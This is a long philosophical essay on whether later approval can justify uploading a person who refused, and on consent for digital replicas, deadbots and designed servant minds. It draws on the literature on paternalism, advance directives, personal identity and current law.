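The view must also explain who holds a veto at each point in time. The woman on the table can cancel 30 years of eager agreement in a moment, and the woman who refuses at 40 can consent at 45. Once an upload exists, she can presumably veto her own deletion or a plan to put her back in a body, so the veto cannot belong only to humans or only to earlier selves. But if the upload is the same person as the woman who refused, it is not obvious why she cannot waive that refusal retroactively.

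## A competent refusal and a changed person's approval

Suppose the operator uploads the woman of 40 against her will. Ten years later the upload is sane, well informed and glad he did it, and she gives up any complaint against him. A defender may conclude that the operator did nothing wrong. That is true only if he neither harmed her, by making her life go worse than it otherwise would have, nor wronged her, by doing something to her that she was entitled to refuse.

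A person can be harmed and wronged separately. A surgeon may harm a patient who knowingly accepted a risky operation without wronging him. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) discusses an example of wrong without harm, in which a gang knocks a traveller out and he misses a plane that later explodes. He is glad to have missed it, but he still thinks the gang acted wrongly, and he may demand compensation. In another of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still ask the prankster to pay for the soaked belongings.

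The upload's gladness is some evidence that the operator did not harm the woman, although approval produced by the choice being judged is open to doubt. But whether he wronged her depends on whether anyone entitled to permit the uploading did so. When he acted, only the woman could have permitted it, and she refused. The defender must therefore show that permission can be given after the act.

### Consent after the fact

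Gerald Dworkin had applied future-oriented consent only to children, but the philosopher Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), made actual consent the basis for coercing anyone for their own good. In her theory, as quoted in the notes to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), a person can consent before or after the interference. Even a disposition to consent once someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information is enough. In her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter held that consent does not justify an act if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it comes from missing information or a logical error. If the operator had adjusted an upload to approve, that approval would fail this test, but approval the upload reached without tampering might pass.

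Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up. The woman had a right against being uploaded when the operator started the scan, and it is hard to see how anything she says ten years later could remove the right she had then. According to Chwang, Van De Veer called this idea "surpassingly mysterious" and asked whether it required causes to work backwards in time. Peter Gardner thought that consent, like permission, by its nature concerns the present or the future. Van De Veer also pointed out that a person might be hit by a car before she approved, so whether the one who acted on her had acted rightly would depend on luck.

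Chwang defends consent after the fact by arguing that most objections to it apply equally to consent given in advance. One of these objections concerns luck. A surgeon may have excellent evidence that a patient agreed to an operation even though the patient refused and someone deceived the surgeon. Bad luck can undermine reliance on either kind of consent if we judge acts by the actual facts, but it undermines neither if we judge them by what the agent could reasonably expect.

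Chwang answers the charge of incoherence by arguing that consent has little to do with gladness. You can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to your own. He says consent is a matter of not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. People can clearly do that afterwards, as Chwang did when a graduate student cited a draft of his paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. He had no wish to be cited, but he didn't mind and said so.

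The law allows something similar. If an assistant buys a painting in a collector's name without her authority, the collector can usually adopt the purchase, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. So it is not absurd to think that a later decision can change the standing of an earlier act.

But neither example supports the operator's case. When the collector adopts the purchase, she settles who owns the painting and who must pay for it. That doesn't show that expecting her to like the painting entitled her assistant to spend her money. If she dislikes it, she can also decline the purchase and be roughly where she was before, whereas the person who was uploaded can't undo the upload by rejecting it.

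Giving up a complaint also differs from never having had one. Chwang tentatively suggests that consent after the fact may be a form of forgiveness, but there must be a wrong to forgive. If a householder forgives a burglar and declines to press charges, the burglar still should not have broken in, and picking a forgiving victim would be no defence. The upload may decide that nobody should punish the operator, and others should probably respect her decision, but it would not mean that he had been free to ignore her refusal at 40.

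### Refusal and silence

Chwang's most persuasive cases also involve no prior refusal. Chwang had not told the student to leave his draft alone. He also discusses John Stuart Mill's example of an official who sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, having no time to warn him, pulls him back. He thinks that consent after the fact could help justify medical research in emergencies, where doctors often cannot ask the patient first. In such cases someone has to act on a guess about what a person would say, and the person's later reaction shows whether the guess was right. The operator does not need to guess, because the woman has told him.

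The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* also discusses the bridge. If the man condemns the official afterwards, the official was still right to stop him the first time, provided the official did not know the man would object. But the official may not stop him again. The woman's refusal puts the operator in the position of an official who has already heard the man say he knows about the bridge and wants to cross.

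Chwang would treat the woman's refusal and the upload's approval as a change of mind, which can happen before an act as well as after it. Someone may say no while sober and yes an hour later while drunk. He doesn't offer a general rule for which answer counts, though he is sure that an opinion held before brainwashing outweighs one held after it. He also considers a man who has sex with unwilling women because he expects them to consent afterwards. His main reply is that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. If sex is intimate enough to need such rules, surely an operation that dismantles a person's brain is too, so Chwang's defence of later consent gives the operator very little help.

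In *Paternalism and Consent*, Douglas Husak rejects the appeal to later consent more directly. He imagines that his wife leaves him and breaks his heart, and that he later marries someone he loves more. He would then agree that his first wife had done him a favour. But if the division of their property depended on whether he had agreed to the separation, she could hardly claim that he had consented just because he was now glad.

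In Husak's view, reasonableness justifies interfering with someone for her own good. His example is a father who withholds ice cream from his four-year-old son, Billy, until Billy eats his vegetables. This is reasonable because the restriction is slight, health is obviously valuable, the method will probably work, Billy is badly placed to decide for himself, and his father is well placed to decide for him. Billy's opinion at 30 would not change any of this, and his father would still have been right if Billy had died at five.

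The operator does badly by these standards. Replacing the woman's body is about as severe an interference as possible, and the two disagree about whether an upload's life is better than hers. She is also competent and informed, and he is not her guardian. Husak's approach protects her less firmly than a veto would, though, because he says only that competence makes interference harder to justify, not that it always rules it out. Someone who follows Husak could allow a tiny restriction on an adult for an enormous and certain benefit, but uploading her would be a major interference.

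### Earlier and later wishes in dementia

Families and doctors already have to choose between the earlier and later wishes of patients with dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach. Doctors should follow any advance directive, meaning written instructions the patient left while competent. If there is none, whoever decides for the patient should try to work out what she would have chosen, and fall back on what is generally good for people only if that is impossible. Courts first developed this approach for patients who had permanently lost consciousness and so could not acquire new wishes, as patients with dementia often can.

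The best-known example in this debate is Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student described as carefree and always cheerful. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably save her. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* acknowledges that withholding them may seem cruel. Dworkin thought it would be crueller to ignore the directive, because that would violate her autonomy and dignity.

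Dworkin argued that following the directive would also be better for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which people have in things they enjoy, from critical interests, which concern what makes their lives go well by their own deepest standards. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* illustrates the first kind with casually enjoying golf. People who dislike golf are not making a mistake, and their lives are no worse for it. Margo's pleasure in her day is an experiential interest, whereas her earlier conviction that her life should not end in dementia expressed a critical one. Dworkin thought that critical interests generally matter more, and that Margo could no longer form new ones.

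His argument from autonomy depends on Margo having altogether lost the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self", which is what he understood autonomy to be. In his view, a patient without this ability has no standing to overrule the person she used to be. He did not think that losing the ability to make complicated medical decisions was enough, since such a patient might still run much of her own life.

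The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that healthy people know too little about dementia to bind themselves in this way, and that many people take life as it comes and have no overall plan that an illness could spoil. She wanted doctors to attend to the patient in front of them. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a similar view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents a related argument that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is unclear how interests she had only in the past can be relevant.

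Husak gives some support to Dresser's doubts about prediction. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but many who become disabled want very much to go on living. He thinks they may understand their preferences better once they have the condition. A defender of uploading could likewise say that people may understand their preferences better once they are uploaded, but the finding bears on how to treat people who are already disabled, not on whether to disable anyone.

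Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, gives more weight than Ronald Dworkin did to what a patient with dementia values now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, she separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may care deeply about her family and believe it is good to help others, but be too confused to act on either value. Earlier in life she may have prized independence above everything and refused in advance to have her life prolonged. Dworkin would give priority to the earlier refusal because she can no longer govern herself, whereas Jaworska would give priority to what the patient values now and have someone else help her pursue it.

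Jaworska's view seems better for a patient like this, who still has commitments of her own. The right choice is less clear for a patient who has only passing pleasures and fears, and the Dutch courts faced a question closer to that one.

### The Dutch case of 2016

In April 2016 a doctor in a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. After her diagnosis, the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in an institution for people with dementia. She later revised the document to say she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she was often distressed and said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was not yet so bad. The doctor judged that the woman no longer understood what euthanasia was.

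The doctor put a sedative in the patient's coffee without telling her. When the patient started to get up during the procedure, her family held her down and the doctor continued. A euthanasia review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal requirements, partly because the directive was ambiguous. Prosecutors charged the doctor in the first such case under the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002, and in 2019 a court in The Hague declined to convict her.

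In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands let that outcome stand and set aside a disciplinary decision against the doctor. It held that a doctor may, but need not, act on a written request for euthanasia when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express a wish. The request must cover that situation, and the doctor must meet the law's other conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may look beyond the literal wording of the request, but must watch for behaviour or remarks that suggest the patient's condition differs from the one it describes. If the doctor expects the patient to become agitated, she may give a sedative beforehand.

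The patient's resistance makes this case very uncomfortable, and on Jaworska's view we would have to ask whether the patient's remark that things were not yet so bad expressed something she still valued. But even the doctor's strongest supporters appealed to permission the patient had given while competent. Nobody suggested that the doctor could have relied on approval the patient might give later. If the case bears on the woman of 40 at all, it supports taking her competent refusal seriously.

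### Gaining capacities instead of losing them

A defender might reply that Margo's earlier self has authority over her later self because the earlier self had the better mind. If so, perhaps the upload should have authority over the woman, since it would have a better mind than she does.

Ronald Dworkin and Jaworska each set a threshold and ask whether the patient has fallen below it, rather than ranking people like this. The woman at 40 has settled values and can act on them, so she is far above both thresholds. The upload would be above both too. So on either view, the woman decides what happens to her now, and the upload decides for herself once she exists.

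So the woman cannot control everything by directive either. Suppose she leaves instructions that if anyone uploads her against her will, somebody should delete the upload. The upload turns out to love her life and begs not to be deleted. Ronald Dworkin's defence of directives does not support deleting her, because it relies on the later person having lost her autonomy. The operator would have wronged the woman by making the upload, but that would be no reason to kill the upload.

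The cases also differ in whether the changed person already exists when the decision is made. Margo has dementia whatever her doctors decide, so they already have a cheerful patient whose life depends on antibiotics. The operator is deciding before any upload exists.

A cure for dementia would be a medical case in which someone gains capacities. If doctors could restore Margo's mind with an injection and she pulled her arm away, most people would think they should find a gentle way to give it to her. She cannot now weigh the decision, and the cure would return her to values she had held for decades. So the prospect of greater capacities can justify overriding resistance, but in this case it does so because Margo, unlike the woman, lacks the capacity to refuse.

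### Whether the upload is the same person

So far the woman and her upload have counted as one person. If they are two people, the defender is relying on the approval of someone other than the woman.

The upload can be content only if it is conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends a version of Karnofsky's argument from replacing neurons one at a time. He adds that replacing one tiny component could hardly end experience all at once, and he finds it much less plausible that experience would gradually fade than that it would remain. He assumes that a computer can copy what neurons do, and he acknowledges that some theorists think only biological systems can be conscious. If they are right, nobody can cite the upload's contentment.

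Even if uploads are conscious, they may not be the people who were scanned. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have experiences just like his, but if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would be dead. Chalmers gives an argument on each side, using a character called Dave:

- **Against survival:** A machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and starts an upload. Dave is still there in his body, with his friends and possessions, and the upload seems to be a copy. If that upload is not Dave, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn it into him.
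- **For survival:** Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months nothing biological is left in it. No single replacement seems to kill him, so Dave seems to survive the whole process. If he also survives when surgeons do it over hours, or over seconds, it is hard to say why he should die when they do it all at once.

The two arguments cannot both be sound. Someone who accepts the first can answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages are what let Dave survive. Someone who accepts the second can say that Dave divides in the first case and survives, in a way, as both the man and the upload. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive sudden, destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before trying it.

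Most philosophers who answered a question on mind uploading in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, were more pessimistic. It asked whether uploading, with the brain "replaced by digital emulation", was survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death and about 27% towards survival. The 2009 survey had asked only about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death, and that the answers depended heavily on people's theories of identity. Those who thought psychological continuity makes someone the same person favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

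These percentages show that someone who refuses because she expects to die is not being ignorant or hysterical. They are not the odds that the woman would survive, since a majority of philosophers can be wrong.

The upload would remember refusing, remember the scan, and say that she was still herself, whether the woman had survived or had died and somebody else had woken up with her memories. Her testimony, however honest, is therefore no evidence that the woman survived.

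If the upload is somebody else, she also cannot give up the woman's complaint. A niece who inherits a house after someone kills her aunt may love living there, but she cannot forgive the killer on her aunt's behalf. If the upload is the woman, she can forgive the operator for what he did to her. But he would still have acted without her agreement, and most of those philosophers would say he risked killing her.

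Parfit's Russian nobleman shows how this question affects promises. When the older nobleman asks his wife to cancel the gift of land to the peasants, she would normally be free to agree, since a person who receives a promise can release whoever made it. Parfit suggests that she may believe only the young man could release her from her promise to refuse, and that he no longer exists. Joel Feinberg would reach the same result without treating the nobleman as two people, because he held that a person can freely give up the right to change his mind later. Husak thinks that this takes personal sovereignty too far. If someone bars himself from casinos for life and returns years later, apparently no less competent, Husak sees no reason why the earlier decision must always take priority.

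The woman is refusing to upload now, and she can still change her mind and ask for it at 60. Unlike the nobleman, she is not trying to bind an unwilling older self, so she does not need Feinberg's principle.

### Everyone else's consent

Elmore applies the same complaint to the whole of humanity. She recalls that her friends who hoped for a singularity saw no need to "worry about the consent of everyone else on Earth". If someone uploaded eight billion people expecting them to approve later, and 99% did, the approval of the rest could not make up for the wrong done to the 80 million who did not.

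Enthusiasts can reasonably reply that blocking the change also imposes on people. Consider a man of 80 with a failing heart who understands uploading and wants it more than anything. If the government bans it because most voters find it repellent, he will die. His wish is as competent as the woman's refusal, and he holds it now. Husak remarks that few people think the gambling bans in Hawaii and Utah violate an important liberty, but banning a man's only chance of staying alive would be a more serious restriction.

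This reply does defeat the idea that nobody may upload until everyone agrees. But the man wants to upload himself, which he can do without uploading anyone else and even though the woman refuses to be uploaded. A voluntary option gives both of them what they ask for. *Closer to One*, a hopeful forum post about people merging with AI, also supports letting people "simply have a choice", and describes a preference for dying naturally as no cause for concern.

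Some options become hard to refuse once enough people take them. Chalmers expects he might one day choose between uploading and living on in "an increasingly slow biological embodiment". Employers might stop hiring people who think at the speed of a brain. If most of the woman's neighbours uploaded, she would lose their company, but she could not fairly forbid them to go, any more than a villager can forbid the young to move to the city. It would be worse if they took over the farmland for data centres or let the last hospital close, because refusing to upload could then leave her without food or medical care. Uploading is therefore voluntary only if those who stay behind are left with the means to live.

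Some parts of the transition may not be optional for anyone. If a few companies build machines far more capable than people, everyone will live with the results, including any risk of disaster. Individual consent can't settle whether to allow this, because if any one person's objection could stop it, or any one person's enthusiasm could start it, that person would be deciding for everyone else. The fairest way to decide is probably a public procedure that gives both sides a say and limits what the winners may do. For example, a majority might legitimately permit the machines and still have no right to upload the woman.

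Delay disadvantages those who want the transition immediately, because the man of 80 may die before the delay ends. But they need a stronger case than those who want to wait, because people can lift a ban but may be unable to reverse the transition.

Surveys give some idea of what such a procedure would now produce. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The 64% includes both people who would accept such AI once it was shown to be safe and people who would never accept it, so we cannot tell from it how many reject the transition itself.

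Large surveys about uploading are harder to find, but in November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a milder change, computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. In the results, published in 2022, 78% said they would not want an implant, while 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. So many of those who would refuse an implant were not sure it would be bad for others to have them. The implants would be more acceptable, 59% said, if people could turn the effects on and off.

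## The consent of replicated persons

The operator can replicate the woman of 40 for her brother's simulated paradise without forcing her into a scanner, because he has obtained years of her messages and a detailed brain scan that a hospital made for other reasons. If she complains, her brother can answer, as Elmore's engineer did, that the replica will want whatever he wants. On this view, the replica's desires determine whether copying her was acceptable.

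Asking the replica seems reasonable, since it will be the one eating dinner with him and laughing at his jokes. But the woman may also have a complaint, and the replica's willingness may not resolve it. How much that willingness counts also depends on how closely the replica resembles her.

### Faithful and altered replicas

A faithful replica wakes up with the woman's memories, her low opinion of her brother's plans, and her wish to live among people whom nobody designed. Its last memory is of lying in a hospital scanner, expecting to go home. It will probably object to being where it is, and it may refuse to act as her brother's contented sister. If its wishes settle the matter, her brother should not have had it made.

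The operator can avoid this by altering the replica until it agrees, but its agreement then shows only that the alteration worked, not what the woman would accept. He produced that agreement for the brother, who benefits from it. A replica similar enough to the woman to speak for her will probably refuse.

This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because some faithful replicas would consent. A retired teacher might be delighted for a copy of him to go on teaching, and a faithful copy would probably be delighted too. The copy's answer would be excellent evidence of the teacher's views, but the operator could have asked the teacher himself, and can ask the copy only after making it.

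A faithful replica of the woman might also change its mind. It cannot go back to her home and friends, because she is still there, so it may decide that her brother's company is better than none. That would not be consent to being created, just as someone who wakes up on a ship far from land and agrees to help in the kitchen has not agreed to the voyage.

The operator could even get a yes without altering anything. Suppose he starts many faithful replicas, each on a different simulated morning, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of *n* replicas agrees is

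1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 95% for 300 replicas. He can keep one that agrees and delete the rest. Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, suggests that digital people might copy themselves hundreds of times to attack a problem and keep only the most successful version. Used to obtain consent, the same method would yield a willing replica of almost anyone. An honest operator would have to count the refusals.

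An alteration spoils a replica's consent only if the replica would have refused without it. In one of Karnofsky's sketches, a woman called Alice uploads herself and asks for a body that is a few inches taller and free of back pain. Changes like these would probably not affect whether a replica wanted to live with somebody's brother. A commenter on the forum essay *Resurrection through simulation* observes that clones behave and remember as their makers intended, "which proves nothing". The commenter was discussing whether copies could show that a person survives copying, but agreement that depends on such an alteration is equally poor evidence that the original would have agreed.

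The brother can reply that nobody chooses their starting desires, as defenders do about upbringing. If that doesn't discredit the woman's wishes, it seems unfair to discredit the replica's because they came from a technician.

This reply defends the replica well. If the replica enjoys playing chess with him, the fact that someone gave it that taste is no reason to stop it from playing. But the reply depends on treating the replica as a person with its own wishes, so the replica can no more waive his sister's complaint than a neighbour could.

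### What the original can object to

Even if the woman never visits her brother's world and nobody touches her body, she can still object to losing her privacy. A stolen diary contains only what she wrote down, but a faithful replica can answer questions about what she told her doctor, what her friends told her in confidence, or what she really thought of her brother's wedding. If it refuses to answer, he can restart it and ask more cleverly, because it won't remember his first attempt.

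Even a partial record can reveal a lot about a person. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes a project by Laokoon, a Berlin art collective that obtained five years of a stranger's anonymised Google searches. The artists used them to reconstruct her life, filmed an actress re-enacting it, then tracked her down and introduced her to the actress. The woman found the reconstruction strikingly accurate in many places, including how she had felt at the time. She ended the meeting when she could no longer separate her own memories from the performance.

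The woman can also object to what her brother does with her likeness. He might humiliate the replica, use it for sex, or have it praise everything she despises. She may have a stake in this even if she never finds out, just as she may when friends mock her behind her back.

Her brother might answer that he can already imagine her in any scene he likes. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm consider a similar objection, about an employee who throws darts at a painting of his boss in his own bedroom. They would allow this, but they see a difference in kind between damaging a picture and trying to recreate how someone functions. Recreating her takes much more personal data, and the result is hard to keep private. A novelist who bases a character on his sister is an intermediate case, but a replica that can recite her medical history is very different from a painting.

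### A minimal principle for digital duplicates

Danaher and Nyholm discuss this example while defending a principle for what they call digital duplicates, meaning partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Chatbots trained on one person's writing are an example. They introduced it in 2024 as the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle, and Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes combining it with enforceable legal rights. On their principle, it is permissible to make and use a duplicate if all of these conditions hold:

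- The person it copies gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It does at least some good, by a standard that others could accept.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person to be there.

Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all these conditions is enough to make a duplicate acceptable, so one that fails a condition might still be acceptable. But they set a high standard for consent. The person must know who is copying them and why, be able to try the duplicate before others use it, and remain free to withdraw. Current practice can be much looser. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Evan Ratliff explains that a minute or two of audio is enough to clone a voice, and that a leading company only has users tick a box confirming that the speaker agreed.

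Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people", nevertheless let researchers make a chatbot from his work. Karpus and Strasser report that the agreement barred third parties from accessing the chatbot and required that it not outlive him. The team deleted it after he died. Danaher and Nyholm think this project met their conditions. They suspect that reducing the risks will usually be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. According to Pondering AI's *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, Danaher stresses this difficulty and declines to have himself duplicated.

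The brother's replica of his sister fails the consent condition because she never agreed to it. It may also fail the condition about presence. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone too busy to talk to his spouse in the evening who sends a duplicate instead, which misses the point of the conversation. Likewise, dinner with a sister is valuable partly because she chose to come.

The woman's claim doesn't depend on whether the thing at her brother's table has a mind. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues write in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* that digital duplicates can reproduce aspects of a person's psychology, values and way of communicating, depending on how developers train them. A chatbot that did this without feeling anything could still give away her secrets and insult her friends in her voice. The same claim therefore arises with today's chatbots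 and avatars.

If the woman gave permission and later withdrew it, it would matter whether the replica was conscious. Dennett's colleagues could delete his chatbot without much worry, but the woman would have no more right to have a conscious replica killed than to have an upload killed. She could fairly make smaller requests, perhaps that her brother stop using the replica, that nobody question it about her private life, and that it take another name and face.

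### Permission to be reconstructed

Some people have consented to being recreated after they die, before the technology exists. In September 2010 Giulio Prisco (2010), who blogs about futurism, published a statement addressed "to whom it may concern". He assumed that by 2060 he would be dead, AI would be able to reconstruct minds from email accounts and other records, and cracking an account's password would be illegal without the consent of its owner or the owner's heirs. On those assumptions, he gave Google and others permission to read everything in his Gmail account and use it to bring him back as an upload, and said he wanted them to.

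The AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted the same statement on his own blog that day, changing the size of the account from 5 gigabytes to 20. Another writer published a version with substantial changes, including a caveat excluding torture worlds, simulations in which the reconstructed person would suffer terribly. The writer thought such simulations unlikely but saw no harm in ruling them out.

These statements are much better than a guess about what a dead person would have wanted, but they also show how hard it is to consent to something so distant. Prisco acknowledged that his account held private information about his correspondents, which was not his to release, and he invited others to give permission too because this would make the reconstructions more accurate. He asked for a reconstruction accurate enough to count as uploading him, so his permission would not cover a more obliging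 version. Because emails leave out most of a life, engineers would have to fill the gaps with guesses, perhaps based on what people are usually like. The more they guessed, the less clearly his permission would apply to the result.

His statement also doesn't limit what the reconstructed Prisco may be used for. A museum might want to exhibit him, for example. Excluding torture removes the worst possibility, but nobody can list in advance everything they would object to in a world 50 years away.

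In an online discussion of the statements, one reader objected that giving permission shows only that the writer thinks someone should reconstruct him, not that anyone should. The objection is correct, since a patient's consent to a useless operation removes one objection to it but doesn't give the surgeon a reason to operate. A future society would still have to ask whether the reconstructed person's life would be good, and whether the computing power would do more good if used for something else.

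*Resurrection through simulation* proposes bringing back the dead without their permission, by simulating history so that it matches all the surviving evidence. This would recreate their suffering, but the essay replies that very few people prefer non-existence to the lives they have, and that the simulated people could then enjoy a joyful afterlife. This is a strong version of deferring to later desires, applied to people who can no longer refuse. A peasant who buried three of her children and still preferred being alive to being dead might not agree to bury them again, even for the sake of an afterlife.

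### Simulating the dead today

People can already talk to chatbots that imitate the dead, often called deadbots. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish the people whose data goes into a deadbot, those who hold that data after the death, and those who are meant to talk to the deadbot. One person can have more than one of these roles. In one of their invented scenarios, Bianca uses a service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. Bianca has Laura's texts and voice messages, but that doesn't mean Laura agreed to this use.

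Bianca later feels that she has disrespected Laura's memory and wants a meaningful way to turn the deadbot off, but the company has not provided one. According to the University of Cambridge, where they work, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to consider respectful ways of retiring deadbots, perhaps even a digital funeral, and to prevent deadbots from being used in advertising.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend mutual consent: the living people who will talk to a deadbot must agree, as well as the person it imitates. In another of their scenarios, a dying parent secretly pays for a deadbot so that the children can stay in touch, and the children then have to deal with messages they never asked for. The parent's permission to be imitated doesn't oblige anyone to talk to the deadbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also limit these services to adults and require companies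 to be open about what users are interacting with.

Polskie Radio (2025) reported Hollanek's warning that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, although chatbots may speak in their name. People can give permission while they are alive, as Prisco did, but very few have. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that others should normally wait before duplicating someone who has not given permission, as they wait for copyright to expire. They mention 70 years as a typical period, without insisting on it, and allow that there may be exceptions, such as research on public figures. A long wait would protect Laura but leave Bianca with nobody to talk to.

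### Laws on digital replicas

American law gives the person who is copied some protection, mostly against publication and commercial use. In May 2025 the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* argues that the Act should also apply to digital duplicates that imitate a person's voice and manner.

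New York has had a law on digital replicas of dead performers since 2021. In December 2025 the state strengthened its rules, which require the consent of heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's name, image or likeness. An earlier article, *A Right to Be Left Dead*, criticised New York and Louisiana for applying the same criteria to replicas of the living and of the dead. The two cases differ because a living person can refuse or change her mind, whereas heirs may have to guess what the dead person wanted and may profit from the answer.

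Neither the federal Act nor New York's rules were written for the brother's situation, and neither protects the replica. If a company sold him the replica, the woman might be able to sue it for commercial use of her likeness. If he made it himself and showed it to nobody, she would probably have a much weaker case, even though he would have taken far more from her than a photograph.

### Consenting on behalf of someone new

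Nobody can consent to being created, because there is nobody to ask beforehand. A replica can object to the kind of life its maker gave it, but not merely to having been created without its consent, since every child could make the same objection.

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who founded a movement to preserve minds as data, argues in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* that an ethics committee or guardian can consent for a software copy of a person, which she calls a mindclone. Her reason is that parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. She says whoever consents must put the mindclone's interests ahead of the experiment's success.

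Rothblatt wants developers to build a mindclone in stages. They would first build the ability to reason, then the machinery of emotion, then the person's memories, keeping these parts separate so that no self could suffer. They would connect the parts only after that. The committee would first allow a small part of a mind to be conscious for a very short time, much as drug companies begin trials with a tiny dose. If the tests showed distress, the developers would quickly put the mindclone to sleep.

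This could prevent a lot of suffering if the developers were right about when a self first appears. But the comparison with a newborn's treatment is weak. A sick baby already exists and may die if her parents refuse, whereas the committee's refusal leaves no mindclone untreated, because none exists. The committee is giving the developers a licence, and calling it the mindclone's own consent overstates what it is.

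A committee that looks only at the mindclone's welfare might also approve the brother's plan, because an altered replica could be very happy. The committee would need to ask whether the replica could change its mind and what would happen if it did. Putting a distressed mindclone to sleep is humane if the mindclone is in pain, but would also be a convenient way to silence one that was upset about how people treated it.

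Rothblatt thinks that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's consent is enough, as it is for plastic surgery. But a person who chooses surgery lives with the result herself. If the mindclone is someone else, the original may be agreeing to pain that another person will feel. If they are the same person, the brother's position is worse, because he has done the equivalent of ordering surgery on his sister after she refused it.

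Rothblatt also expects the first mindclones to have little or no formal protection, because regulators won't believe there is anyone to protect. These mindclones may therefore be the replicas that most need a guardian and are least likely to have one.

### Beings made to serve gladly

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large animal comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body for dinner. It was bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so clearly. Arthur Dent, the visitor from Earth, is appalled. Another diner replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

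The animal's willingness is a reason to prefer eating it to eating an unwilling cow, so the diner has a point if those are the only choices. But the restaurant could also have served salad, which Arthur tries to order, and the animal's willingness doesn't settle whether anyone should have bred it to want to be eaten.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making artificial people who want to serve. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he considers robots with humanlike minds that love doing chores such as laundry. Such a robot would be doing what it wanted, so Petersen denies that it would be a slave in the ordinary sense. Its designers would not be brainwashing it, because it would have no earlier desires for them to overwrite. Humans also get their basic desires from processes they did not choose. Petersen sees that the argument might equally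 permit making human beings who love to serve. Most people find that much more disturbing, but he thinks it is surprisingly hard to explain what would be wrong with it.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are much more worried. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they imagine an owner who decides to shut down a robot with a humanlike mind because he would rather spend the money for its upkeep on a magazine subscription. He tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They reply that creating someone gives you greater responsibility for them and no right to dispose of them. So even if a replica would not have existed without the brother, he can't do whatever he likes with it.

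*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) considers a conscious space probe whose makers designed it to long for a fatal dive into the sun. The probe would die happy, but the paper argues that if its life matters as much as a human's, its makers have wronged it by leaving it unable to appreciate its own worth. The paper proposes that designers give such beings self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, including ones their makers dislike.

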